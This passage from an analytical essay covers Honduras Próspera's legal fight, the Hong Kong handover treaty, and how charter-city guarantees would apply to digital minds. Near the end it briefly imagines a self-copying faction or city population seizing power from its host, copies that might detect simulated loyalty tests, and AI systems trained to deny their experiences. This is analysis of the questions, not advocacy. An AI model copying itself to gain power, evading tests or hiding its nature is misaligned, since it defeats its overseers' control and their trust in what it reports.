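Próspera's size is hard to measure. People can become e-residents and register companies online, so totals for residents and firms can include people who have never set foot on Roatán. No public body seems to audit these totals or the investment figures, which come mostly from the company. The land is better documented. Criterio.hn's *ZEDE Próspera*, a critical investigation by a Honduran news outlet, found that the zone had incorporated more than four million square metres (about 1,000 acres) through several companies. Much of this is resort property and land awaiting development. The investors' pleading describes luxury infrastructure, the Duna apartment project, and plans for a financial centre and a manufacturing hub. So far Próspera resembles a well-connected resort with a business registry more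 than a city.

### The neighbours' case

Crawfish Rock, a small village of English-speaking Black islanders, is next to the Roatán site. Villagers have said they expected an ordinary tourist development and learned only later that it would have its own government. Honduras Próspera says it had the support of the government, local authorities and nearby communities in 2018 and 2019, and that it has invested in those communities. Both accounts can be true if people welcomed jobs and a new resort without understanding what a ZEDE was.

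The villagers' greatest fear was losing their land, because the 2013 law let the state expropriate property for a zone. Próspera's managers have promised never to accept land taken this way, and no villager seems to have lost any. But the villagers had much the same commitment problem as the investors. A company that needs good relations with its neighbours today might be under different management in twenty years, when the land next door is worth ten times as much. Próspera was asking Crawfish Rock to rely on its word, although it insisted that Honduras put its own commitments in a treaty-backed contract.

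The repeal should have removed the danger, but Próspera argues that the old law still protects existing zones. If Próspera is right, the expropriation clause might survive too.

On the mainland the objection comes from the Garífuna, a people of African and indigenous Caribbean descent who have lived on the coast since the British deported their ancestors from St Vincent in 1797. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Jesuit station Radio Progreso, Pineda (2026) says that the expansion at Satuyé would take place on indigenous territory without prior consultation. Honduras has ratified the international convention that requires governments to consult indigenous and tribal peoples about projects affecting them. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in 2015 that Honduras had violated Garífuna communities' land rights. Próspera can reasonably say that any failure to consult was the government's,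 since the duty rests on the state, but that does little to help the people who live beside the port.

Pineda also complains that the zone will use water, energy and roads that are already scarce, and the projects he lists include data centres. Neighbours with this complaint would probably care little whether the data centres ran ordinary software or digital minds.

### Repeal and the 2024 ruling

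Xiomara Castro won the presidential election of November 2021 on a promise to abolish the zones. Castro is married to Zelaya, whom the army had overthrown in 2009, and her supporters saw the zones as a product of the governments that followed the coup. The outgoing president, Juan Orlando Hernández, was the zones' best-known champion and had led Congress when it dismissed the four judges. The United States soon had him extradited, and his disgrace hurt the zones' reputation. In 2024 an American court sentenced him to 45 years for drug trafficking, though President Trump later pardoned him.

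In April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal both the ZEDE law and the constitutional amendment behind it. The repeal of the law took effect, but repealing the amendment required a second vote in the next annual session, which never took place. Honduras Próspera says this left existing zones in a legal vacuum, with the constitution still providing for ZEDEs but no law to regulate them. The repeal also removed the legal basis for the committee that was supposed to supervise the zones, but Próspera kept operating and, in practice, kept its powers without a supervisor.

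On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court completed the abolition of the ZEDE regime, which Congress had left unfinished. *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (Sarmiento, 2026) reports that a majority of the full court struck down the 2013 amendment and the ZEDE law. The judges found that the regime violated entrenched articles, including those on the country's territorial organisation, justice system and economic planning. They also applied the ruling *ex tunc*, meaning from the origin of the laws, as if the zones had never had a legal basis.

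In its 2025 notice, Próspera argues on six grounds that the ruling can't lawfully be applied to it. Two rely on treaties and four on Honduran law or on faults in the ruling. The most interesting domestic argument relies on a statute under which findings of unconstitutionality "will not affect legal situations that have already been definitively resolved and executed". Próspera also argues that the constitution protects rights people acquired under earlier laws, that the court never heard the private parties it ruled against, and that the judgment is unintelligible and orders no remedy.

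These arguments are much stronger for some of Próspera's activities than for others. If someone bought an apartment in the zone in 2021, the sale is over, and undoing it would punish a buyer who had relied on the law at the time. But Próspera keeps using its powers to tax people, judge them and appoint officials. It's hard to see how next year's taxes could be a situation that was "definitively resolved and executed" before 2024. The complaint about the missing remedy is stronger, because a court that declares a functioning jurisdiction void ought to say what happens to its contracts, companies and residents.

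That omission would be far more serious for digital minds. When a court voids a zone from the start, its human residents are still legal persons, and most of them have a nationality. If a digital mind's only legal personality came from the zone's law, the same ruling would mean that it had never been a legal person. It would never have owned its savings or been a party to its contracts. The companies that Próspera now offers to AI agents depend on a registry whose legal basis the Supreme Court has rejected. The risk of such a ruling is another reason for a host to recognise digital residents in its ordinary national law, preferably before it grants them a charter.

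### An agreement, a prosecutor and a criminal complaint

Nasry Asfura, who belongs to the same party as Lobo and Hernández, became president in January 2026. His government continued to defend the state against Honduras Próspera's damages claim, which El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts at $10.7 billion, but its relations with the company improved. Honduras Próspera also continued to do business. In early July it agreed to collaborate on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

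On 17 July the economic development minister, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Colindres. According to Pineda, who is an opponent, it recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors, which he says amounts to letting Próspera represent the country in economic matters. Helping to attract investors is much less than representing a state. But his main question is fair: why would a government sign an agreement with the head of a body that its own Supreme Court had declared void?

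The truce didn't last. In September Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". The job presumably involves non-criminal cases, since the ZEDE law left criminal law to Honduras, but a prosecutor is a recognisable symbol of state power. Dagoberto Aspra, the state attorney, who represents Honduras in legal disputes, had been thinking about talks with Próspera. *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026) reported that the appointment made him consider legal action, though he still saw some room for an understanding.

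By 21 September Aspra's office had filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and Hernández Franks, alleging treason and usurpation of public functions. Aspra argued that because the ZEDE framework was void from its origin, no appointment made under it is valid in Honduran law (Quintero 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). By this reasoning Colindres held no public office, although a minister had signed an agreement with him two months earlier. The complaint is a request for prosecutors to investigate, not a charge.

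The Supreme Court had not issued a new ruling, though some of the September coverage can give that impression. The decision behind the complaint is the one from September 2024, and Sarmiento mentions no later one.

The National Anti-Corruption Council, a Honduran watchdog, was more practical than either side. Its director, Gabriela Castellanos, said on 18 September that the ruling was only a starting point. She proposed that the state attorney, the zones and other authorities hold talks to settle what the zones may do. Four days later Próspera also asked for talks with the state attorney and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Próspera had an obvious interest in negotiating once its chief executive faced a treason complaint, but that doesn't make talks a bad idea. Two years after the ruling,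 nobody had explained to the people who live and work in the zone which of their arrangements were still valid.

Other critics saw no reason to negotiate. In another Radio Progreso editorial, *Próspera*, Flores (2026) presented the zone's survival as proof that Honduran law punishes only the weak. In late October, Tercera Información reported that popular movements were mobilising against the zones again. Pineda was still denouncing the July agreement at the end of November.

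### What caused the backlash

Foreign investment and tax breaks can't explain the backlash by themselves. Honduras has had free zones since the 1970s, with generous tax exemptions for foreign factories. People have complained about wages and conditions in these zones, but no president won office by promising to abolish them. The ZEDEs differed in having powers of government and in how they got those powers.

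The timing suggests that the zones' conduct did not cause the original opposition. Opponents filed their 50 challenges and the first treason accusation before any zone existed. Congress later repealed the law for all three ZEDEs, including one that mostly grew vegetables. In 2024, the Supreme Court likewise objected to the powers the law handed over, regardless of how any particular zone had used them.

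An earlier complaint also targeted acts of the Honduran state rather than anything Próspera had done on Roatán. In Radio América's *Comisionado presidencial presentará denuncia ante el MP contra involucrados*, a presidential commissioner described plans to accuse people of treason over the constitutional amendment, the ZEDE law, the appointments to the supervising committee and a change to the sales tax.

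It is harder to say how much of the damage came from Congress's dismissal of the judges. The dismissals can't have started the opposition, which had already won in court, but they gave opponents a new argument. Before December 2012, the dispute was about whether charter cities were a good idea and whether the constitution allowed them. Afterwards, opponents could say that the zones existed only because Congress had fired the judges who blocked them. Próspera couldn't rebut that with anything it built or by treating its neighbours well.

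Votes in Congress were a poor guide to how secure the zones were. If the jurists' list of 126 legislators is a fair indication, the first law had almost unanimous support, and the repeal in 2022 was unanimous. Voters had elected the Congress that passed the first law a few months after the coup, when many of Zelaya's supporters were boycotting politics, so the people most likely to undo the deal were not in Congress to vote on it. Anyone founding a digital-mind polity would do well to get the consent of the party likely to win the next election, since support from the party in power is easier to get but protects the deal less.

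The fifty-year guarantee probably made the conflict worse. It was meant to reassure investors, but it also meant that opponents couldn't wait for a better government to renegotiate the terms, so they tried to abolish the arrangement instead. A shorter guarantee with a scheduled review might have attracted less money at first, but it would have given critics a chance to seek changes short of abolition.

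Próspera's own conduct matters more for the local opposition and for the events of 2026. Crawfish Rock's complaints are about a particular developer and what it told people. The September complaint also arose from Próspera's conduct, because it chose to swear in a prosecutor when it had a sympathetic president, a two-month-old agreement and a state attorney who was open to talks. If the law had been undisputed, this might have been a minor administrative appointment. But the Supreme Court had declared the zone void two years earlier, so the appointment gave the state attorney a reason to treat the zone's leaders as criminals.

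## The record of guarantees: Próspera's arbitration and the Hong Kong treaty

The treason complaint is a matter for Honduran prosecutors, but Honduras Próspera's case against the state is before three arbitrators whom no Honduran government can dismiss. The case tests whether a state's promise will hold after a change of government when foreigners can sue over it. Hong Kong's guarantee was instead a treaty in which China promised Britain that it would leave the city's system unchanged for fifty years.

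### The stability agreement and the trade treaty

Honduras Próspera signed its stability agreement in March 2021 with the zone's technical secretary, according to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, is the World Bank body that administers the case. Honduras denies that the agreement binds the state. The arrangement was odd, because the official who promised that Honduras would not change the zone's rules also ran the zone. But the ZEDE law had given that official the power to sign such agreements, so Honduras can't easily say that he made up that power.

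The agreement lasts until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after the repeal of the ZEDE law, whichever comes first. Congress repealed the law in April 2022, so on this wording the protection ends in April 2032. The company claims fifty years of protection, based partly on Honduras's investment treaty with Kuwait.

Honduras Próspera, a Delaware corporation, brought its claim under CAFTA-DR, a trade treaty between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The treaty lets American investors bring claims against a member state before arbitrators. One clause requires Honduras to treat American investors at least as well as investors from any other country. The company says that Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors fifty years of legal stability in a separate treaty, and that Americans must therefore get fifty years too. If the arbitrators reject this argument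 and limit the company's guarantee to ten years, they will presumably award it less.

### What each side argues

Honduras Próspera's *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025) relies mainly on the treaty's promise of "fair and equitable treatment". Honduras created the zones, advertised them abroad, approved this one and guaranteed its rules in writing. The company says that it invested because of those guarantees, and that the state then repealed the law, refused to say whether existing zones still had any rights, and harassed the people running this one. Erick Brimen, its chief executive, testified that the government's conduct had made it impossible to reach his goal of raising $500 million by 2025.

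The company also alleges expropriation, but only if Honduras takes the position that the company's rights no longer exist. It makes the claim conditional because it maintains that the zone is still lawful. It therefore has to argue both that its rights are valid and that Honduras has ruined their value. Both could be true, since doubt about a zone's legal status can drive away investors even if the zone later proves lawful.

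Honduras has raised six objections to the tribunal's power to hear the case. One relies on a treaty exception for a state's essential security. Próspera's 2019 charter gives that objection some support because it provides for the zone's own police, intelligence services, prosecutors and prisons. However, a Honduran committee supervised the zone when it adopted the charter.

Honduras also argues that the zone's founding did not comply with the ZEDE law. The supervising committee certified the zone on 29 December 2017, the same day the company formally applied, so it probably did not examine the application carefully unless it had done so earlier. But even if the committee was careless, Honduras appointed it, and a company would ordinarily expect to rely on an official certificate.

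### The objection about local courts

Honduras first argued that the case should be dismissed because the company had never sued in a Honduran court. International law traditionally expects foreigners to try the local courts before bringing an international claim. The ICSID Convention drops this requirement unless a state insists on it, and Honduras argued that it had imposed the requirement in its 1988 decree approving the convention. Honduras had never notified ICSID of this condition and apparently had not raised it in four earlier cases.

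In February 2025 the tribunal accepted that the decree had validly required investors to finish in the local courts before going to arbitration, but ruled that Honduras had later waived this condition. CAFTA-DR makes investors give up any right to start or continue local proceedings before they can go to arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish those proceedings first.

Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* points out a gap in this reasoning. The treaty gives investors three years to bring a claim, so a company could sue locally first and sign the waiver later. Honduras's Supreme Court did rule on the ZEDE regime within three years of the repeal, in a case someone else had brought. The criticism seems right, but the tribunal had a second reason that doesn't depend on the waiver. A local lawsuit by the company would have been futile because the Supreme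 Court had declared the whole regime void from the start.

In January 2026 Honduras asked the tribunal to decide its six objections before hearing the rest of the case. This saves time if one of the objections ends the case. The tribunal refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued on 19 March. It expected the security and founding objections to involve much the same facts as the main dispute, and Honduras conceded that the other four would not end the whole case. Honduras had also reserved the right to raise further objections later, and the tribunal was concerned that delay would deny justice.

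The next step was to take evidence in Honduras. Quintero reported that in September Aspra, the state attorney, said the arbitrators would visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. They would probably learn more from such a visit about how much the company has lost than about which side was right.

### Leaving ICSID and coming back

In February 2024 President Castro's government gave notice that Honduras would leave ICSID, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The withdrawal did not stop the Próspera case, because the ICSID Convention preserves any consent to arbitration that a state gave before its notice.

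Castro's successor, Asfura, signed the convention again on 6 March 2026. He said at the ceremony, "This does not weaken the country; it strengthens it" (ICSID (2026)). Honduras had ratified it by mid-July (ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026)), and its membership resumed on 16 August (Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026)). Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return because they think the system puts foreign capital ahead of communities' rights.

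A government can withdraw this kind of guarantee from future investors but not from those who have already sued. Under that rule, residents of a digital city who were created after the host's withdrawal might have less protection than the minds they were copied from.

### How much the company is claiming

Reports of the size of the claim differ by more than $9 billion. The International Institute for Sustainable Development puts it at $10.8 billion in *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims*, and El Mostrador reported $10.7 billion in June 2026. But in April the legal news service Mealey's had reported $1.6 billion, in *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

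The larger figure comes from Honduras Próspera's *Request for Arbitration* (2022). It estimated that losses would be several billion dollars, and might be "as high as US$ 10.775 billion", if Honduras persisted and destroyed what remained of the investment, which had not happened when the request was filed.

In its memorial of October 2025, the company asks for $1.63 billion, or roughly 4 percent of Honduras's annual output. The old figure would have been more than a quarter. The new claim is the difference between what the company's experts estimate its business would have been worth without the repeal, $1.69 billion, and what they estimate it is actually worth, $63.7 million. The company also wants $1 million for threats and damage to its reputation, plus its legal costs and interest from the date of the award.

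Even the smaller claim consists mostly of profits the company never made. Based on forecasts for a young zone, the company's experts estimate that the business would be worth about 27 times its current value without the repeal. Arbitrators are often wary of such forecasts when a business has no long record of profits, so they could find Honduras at fault and still award much less than the company claims.

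They could also reject the claim altogether. In October 2026 another ICSID tribunal decided that it had no power to hear a Mexican company's $460 million claim against Honduras (Sarmiento 2026, *¡Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*).

The company would prefer to have its rights restored and be compensated only for its losses in the meantime. But CAFTA-DR lets a losing state pay damages instead of returning what it took, so the arbitrators can order Honduras to pay for breaking its promise but can't force it to restore the company's rights.

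### When a possible award deters repeal

A host that cares only about money will keep its promise if *p* × *A* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that it ends up paying an award, *A* is the size of the award and *G* is its gain from repeal.

Several things have to happen before a host pays. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the investor sues, an 80 percent chance that the tribunal accepts the case, a 50 percent chance that the investor then wins and a 70 percent chance that the state pays. Multiplying these gives a *p* of about 25 percent, so an award of $1.63 billion would have an expected cost of about $410 million.

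The next table uses two invented figures, a $200 million gain to the host from repeal and a $300 million award. The other amounts come from the company's pleadings.

| Award | Chance of payment needed to deter repeal |
|---|---|
| $10.775 billion, the highest estimate in 2022 | 2 percent |
| $1.63 billion, the claim in 2025 | 12 percent |
| $300 million, a partial award | 67 percent |
| $63.7 million, what the company says its business is worth now | Even certain payment would not be enough |

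With a 25 percent chance of payment, only awards above about $800 million would be an effective deterrent. But larger awards are harder to collect. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards as if their own courts had made them, but they usually can't seize the debtor state's embassies and other public property. A poor country might pay $300 million to keep its credit rating but refuse to pay $1.63 billion. If the chance of payment were 60 percent for the smaller award and 10 percent for the larger, the smaller one would deter slightly more, because its expected cost would be $180 million, compared with $163 million for the larger.

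Politicians may also discount costs that their successors will pay. Castro signed the repeal three months after taking office, and the case was still undecided when her term ended. A president who counts only a tenth of the costs to later governments would treat an expected cost of $410 million as $41 million.

The treaty and the agreement were both in force in 2022, and Congress still voted unanimously for repeal. They may have had more influence afterwards. The company acknowledges in its memorial that Honduras has not forced the zone to close, possibly because it fears a larger award. But the company estimates that only $63.7 million of value is left to lose, and the threat of damages gives a host little further reason for restraint once an investor has claimed nearly everything.

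### What China promised Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in December 1984, and Britain handed Hong Kong over on 1 July 1997. China said in the declaration that the city would run its own affairs apart from defence and foreign policy. It would keep its own legislature, police and independent courts, which would have the final say in its cases. Residents would keep their freedoms of speech, the press and assembly. China promised to write these policies into a Basic Law for the city and leave them unchanged for fifty years.

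The two governments registered the declaration at the United Nations as a treaty. It gave Hong Kong's residents no way to sue if China broke it and named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes between the governments. A liaison group of British and Chinese diplomats met until the end of 1999, and no joint body has monitored the treaty since.

In 2019 Hong Kong had months of huge and sometimes violent protests. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a security law on the city without a vote in the city's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. The city's chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases. The city's courts have no jurisdiction over the mainland security agents who work there. In some circumstances, mainland authorities can take over a case and try it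 on the mainland.

Beijing rewrote the election rules the following year. Voters had directly chosen half of the city's 70 legislators, but now they choose 20 of 90. The city's currency, low taxes and commercial courts changed much less.

### London's reading and Beijing's

Britain called the security law a serious breach of the declaration, and since March 2021 it has considered China to be in continuing non-compliance. It bases its case on the declaration's text, which makes the city's own government responsible for public order and gives the city's courts the power of final judgment. That power is hard to reconcile with trials on the mainland. Both governments also agreed to implement everything in the document, including China's policies for the city.

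Beijing regards those policies as a statement of its own intent, not an obligation to Britain. It holds that the treaty's purpose was to return Hong Kong to China, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the city since that happened in 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a "historical document" with no practical significance. Beijing also argues that national security is a matter for the central government in every country, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security legislation that the Basic Law required of it.

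Britain's argument that the treaty still binds China is the stronger one, since a fifty-year promise that expired on the day of the handover would have been pointless. Beijing has a fair point that no state gives up responsibility for its own security, and the treaty did leave defence to the central government. But neither point easily justifies hand-picked judges or trials on the mainland.

No court is likely to settle the matter, because China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and Britain cannot sue there without China's consent. When the security law passed, 27 countries joined a British-led statement at the UN Human Rights Council criticising it, and 53 joined a Cuban-led statement supporting it.

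Britain protested, suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and extended its arms embargo to the city. Its most useful response was to let residents leave for Britain. It had given many of them a special form of British nationality before 1997, and in January 2021 it offered these people and their families visas leading to citizenship. More than 150,000 people had moved this way by 2025. Beijing said the offer broke undertakings Britain had made in 1984, and it stopped recognising the passports that go with this nationality.

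China largely kept its promise for 23 years, although Britain never had a way to enforce it. Self-interest probably explains this more than the treaty does. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent the size of China's in 1997 but less than 3 percent by 2020, so Beijing had less to lose by alarming the city. It left mostly intact the parts of the system that still brought in money, such as the commercial courts, but it had no such financial reason to preserve residents' political rights.

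### Guarantees that digital residents could use

Neither guarantee would do much for a digital mind. Honduras Próspera can win compensation, and Britain can protest and take in people who leave Hong Kong. Investment treaties protect people and companies from the other treaty country, and digital minds currently count as neither. A company acting for them might qualify if it was incorporated abroad, where a ruling like Honduras's 2024 ruling couldn't dissolve it.

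Arbitrators would also come too late. After the repeal in April 2022, the Próspera case had no tribunal until January 2024, and then a challenge by Honduras suspended the proceedings until August. A host could delete a city of digital minds in an afternoon. Even a tribunal already in session couldn't forbid the deletion under CAFTA-DR, which bars arbitrators from blocking the disputed measure while they consider the case.

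Damages would go to the investor, so the more independent the resident minds were, the less a host might have to pay for killing them. The hypothetical mind that keeps 5 cents an hour after running costs makes $438 a year, and an investor who expected a return of 10 percent would pay about $4,380 for that income. Under the usual method of valuation, the mind's owner could claim roughly that amount if the host deleted it. If the mind was free and kept its own earnings, the owner of the data centre would have lost only a tenant.

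Digital residents would need guarantees that work before anyone deletes them, or that at least let them continue somewhere else.

| Guarantee | Who provides it | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on deleting residents, in ordinary national law | Host | Still applies if the host withdraws the charter | A later government can repeal it |
| A bond held in a foreign bank | Host | Pays to run the residents elsewhere | The host may gain more than it forfeits |
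| An advocate with access to a permanent tribunal | Host and guarantor, by treaty | Can get an emergency order within hours | The host can ignore the order |
| Refuge for saved copies | Guarantor | Lets residents resume their lives abroad | The host keeps the copies it has seized |

The bond follows most directly from the deterrence calculation. If payment is almost certain, a bond of slightly more than $200 million deters a breach that would gain the host $200 million, whereas an award with a 25 percent chance of payment has to be four times as large. The host could build up the bond from the city's taxes over ten years at $20 million a year, though the city would also be less tempting to seize while it was small and new. To confirm a breach, the bank would need more than a regular message from the residents, because a host that had captured them might be able to make them send it. It would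 also need an independent inspector in the data centre.

Refuge is the closest equivalent to Britain's visas. The guarantor would store encrypted copies of the residents, update them often and promise to restart them if the host broke its word. If a restored copy counts as the same resident, those who would otherwise have died might lose only a day. Running a million residents at 95 cents an hour each would cost about $8.3 billion a year, which few governments would pay for strangers. But storing paused copies costs very little, so the guarantor could wake them gradually, as work became available to cover their running costs.

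Honoring this guarantee also takes less courage than honoring most others. Britain could admit Hongkongers without confronting China on Chinese territory, and a state could likewise restart digital refugees without sending troops or imposing sanctions. Its voters might still object to a million new workers.

### The digital city's promise to its host

The host also has to trust the city. Beijing and Honduras both defended their actions partly by saying the other side had not met its legal obligations. Hong Kong's government tried to pass a security law in 2003 but shelved the bill after half a million people marched against it, and Beijing later treated this as a failure to meet an obligation. Honduras says Próspera never had a lawful foundation. If a charter doesn't say who decides whether the city has met its obligations, the host will decide.

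A digital city might promise to limit its numbers, pay taxes, admit inspectors and stay out of the host's politics. But a faction that copied itself quickly could soon outnumber the residents who made these promises. The limit on copying therefore has to come first, because every other promise depends on who the citizens are.

The charter could also bind each copy to the promises of the mind it came from. That seems fair for debts but harder to defend for a fifty-year political bargain the copy never chose to join. A regular vote on renewing the bargain would give newcomers a say, but it would make the promise less valuable to the host.

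The host could check such a promise more directly than states can usually check each other's. If the city's negotiators consented, the host could run copies of them through simulated crises to see whether they kept their word when they would gain by breaking it. The results would be useful but far from conclusive, because the copies might suspect a test. The copies would also be minds with interests of their own, and the host would have to decide what to do with them after the test.

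A bond posted by the city would discourage it from evading taxes or exceeding its population limit. It would do little to stop a population that intended to seize power, since that population could take the money back if it succeeded. The host would want control of the electricity to guard against a takeover, but being able to switch the city off would also let the host break its own promise to the city.

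Running the city more slowly would be a less dangerous penalty. If a tribunal found a serious breach, the data centre could run every resident at half speed for a month. They would experience only about two weeks, lose half a month's earnings and fall behind on their contracts, but nobody would die. The slowdown would punish residents who had nothing to do with the breach, as economic sanctions do, so it would suit only violations by the city's government. The host and the guarantor could each hold one of two keys, both needed to slow the machines.

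## Philosophical arguments: what changes when the residents are digital

In the disputes over Próspera and Hong Kong, both sides could take some facts about the residents for granted. Officials could count the residents, most of whom had chosen the place or grown up there. Residents could leave if another country would admit them, and they were much weaker than the state around them. Digital residents might differ from humans in all these respects.

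### Reasoning without an example

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar draw on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's claim that any principle that depends on facts must rest on a deeper one that doesn't. "One person, one vote", for example, depends on the fact that people are easy to count. It presumably rests on the idea that equals should have an equal say. If the facts change, the voting rule can stop making sense even though the deeper idea still holds, and people then need a new rule to express it.

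Charter cities can be examined in the same way, by finding the fact about humans that makes each feature work and asking whether it would hold for digital minds. This kind of argument can show that a familiar justification no longer holds, or that a rule would give absurd results whatever the residents were like, but it can't predict how many minds would copy themselves, what they would want, or how a frightened government would treat them.

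Romer's theory shows how much such arguments can miss. He reasoned carefully that investors would not trust a host without a guarantor, but Shenzhen and Dubai attracted them without one. An argument about digital minds could leave out something just as important, and there is no comparable digital jurisdiction to check it against.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's whole approach is too human, because ideas such as rights and consent come from animals whose evolution made them resent coercion. Its example is a group of AI systems that a political campaign trains to win over voters on social media, and that go on posting after the candidate has lost. Training shaped them to post much as evolution shaped humans to breathe, so a ban might feel to them like suffocation, and asking whether they have a right to free speech would miss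 the point. One of the two philosophers replied that analogy probably does work poorly here, but that deduction from first principles might be even more prone to error. That reply seems fair, especially since the critic's best example relies on an analogy between posting and breathing.

### Copying

A human city grows only as fast as people arrive and have children. If a digital city began with one million residents and doubled every month, it would pass a billion in ten months and eight billion, roughly the number of humans alive, in thirteen. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect such growth to continue as long as new minds earn enough to pay for their hardware.

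An equal share of anything the city distributed would soon be worth almost nothing. A fund that paid one million residents $1,000 a year each would pay less than a dollar each after the population doubled ten times. In a human society, a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction only in the very long run, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that a digital society would need them almost at once.

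Voting has the same problem, and a society could respond by changing one-person-one-vote or by limiting copying. The table shows what could happen in a city of 100 residents if one of them wanted to make 400 copies of itself.

| Rule | Votes for the copier and its copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Every running mind has one vote | 401 of 500 | Rewards whoever copies fastest |
| A mind shares its one vote with its copies | 1 of 100 | Copies that come to disagree with the original have almost no say |
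| Each resident may make one copy a year | 2 of 200, if everyone makes one | Someone has to police every computer |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest vote-sharing, quotas, and a bond that parents would post to cover their offspring's needs. Vote-sharing seems most promising for exact copies, which would mostly have voted alike anyway. It becomes less fair as the copies become less alike. It also doesn't cover a mind that a company designs from scratch, since the company has no vote to share.

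The obvious objection to limiting digital minds' reproduction is that liberal societies don't tell people how many children to have. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would soon limit human reproduction too, because otherwise a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. The limit would therefore depend on how fast someone can reproduce, whether they are human or digital.

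This answer is convincing about limits on making copies but less so about copies that already exist. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two minds with the same functions and experiences should have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Yet they would allow a society to restrict the political power of copies that were mass-produced illegally, even though the copies themselves broke no law. The best defence of this restriction is that equal moral status need not bring an equal vote. Romer assumed the same when he defended cities whose residents could not vote at first.

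Copying would also undermine the safeguard that Sagar proposed for charter cities, a regular referendum on whether to keep the guarantor. A faction could win the vote by copying its members the week before. The city could close the electoral roll a year ahead, but a fast-growing city would then exclude most of its residents from voting.

### How many digital minds there might be

The best-known projections of the digital population come from *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, in which Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities combines two methods. The first estimates demand for possible uses, such as virtual friends, secretaries, robot pets and replacement workers, based on how many customers each might have and how quickly they would adopt it. The second estimates supply by projecting the total computing power of AI chips and assuming that a small share, 0.01 percent in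 the moderate version, will run digital minds.

Together, the two methods suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the 95 percent range covers several orders of magnitude.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one mind. Shiller looks for visible traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and does not require consciousness. He also counts by relationship, so a single model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds, though each might be active for only six hours a week. An electoral official could reasonably count them as a hundred residents or as one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer when a system can copy itself and merge with its copies.

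Shiller assumes that people will build these minds to serve human needs, so they are better seen as a pool of possible citizens, controlled by companies and consumers, than as future citizens. If there were a billion such minds and one in a thousand had a good claim to leave, they would fill a city of a million. But once that city governed itself, human demand for friends and secretaries would no longer limit its growth, so the projections would be little help in predicting its later size.

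### Consent

Romer's defence of charter cities, like Próspera's contract with newcomers, depends on people choosing to enter. A digital resident might never have lived anywhere else, and the people who wrote the rules might also have designed the resident to like those rules. Human children don't choose their birthplace either, but their parents can't decide in advance what the children will approve of.

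Bostrom and Shulman think an AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without it, but they warn that consent is not always enough protection. Suppose an employer offers terrible terms to a thousand digital minds and only one accepts. The employer could then fill a million jobs with copies of that mind, whereas a human who accepted could fill only one. Every worker would have consented to terms that almost all the minds originally asked had refused.

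Companies would also have reasons to train digital minds to agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that developers may train AI systems to prefer servitude, oppose digital rights or deny being sentient, whether or not they are. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 11.5 percent of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. The mean was 23 percent, so some experts expected far more. These are guesses about minds that may never exist, but they show that the experts don't expect to be able to rely on what a digital mind says about itself.

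Shulman and Bostrom nonetheless defend some engineering of preferences. They ask whether humans could permissibly create minds that reliably support human rights and property. The objection is that this resembles genetically engineering children to be loyal, which most people would find disturbing even if the children grew up happy. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give an AI some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone. They add that an engineered child might have suppressed desires that conflict with its loyalty, but designers could perhaps build a digital mind without that conflict.

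The first reply shows that designers have to choose the mind's preferences, but they could still choose ones that don't suit themselves. The second answers a worry about the mind's happiness. Neither reply makes the mind's approval good evidence that a city's rules are fair, because the mind would also have approved of bad rules if its designers had wanted it to.

A charter city for digital minds would therefore need some other basis for its legitimacy. One option is Sagar's, since he judges a city mainly by how well it treats its residents. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. They also suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind veto changes to it, as a safeguard against later tampering. This would protect residents who arrived with views of their own, but it would do little for those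 whose first saved version had already been designed by somebody.

### Exit

When enough people leave a human city, its rulers lose taxpayers and skills, so even unelected rulers have some reason to govern well. A digital resident can leave only if another computer is ready to run it and someone allows the transfer. The city's managers could refuse, or they could send a copy abroad and keep the original at work.

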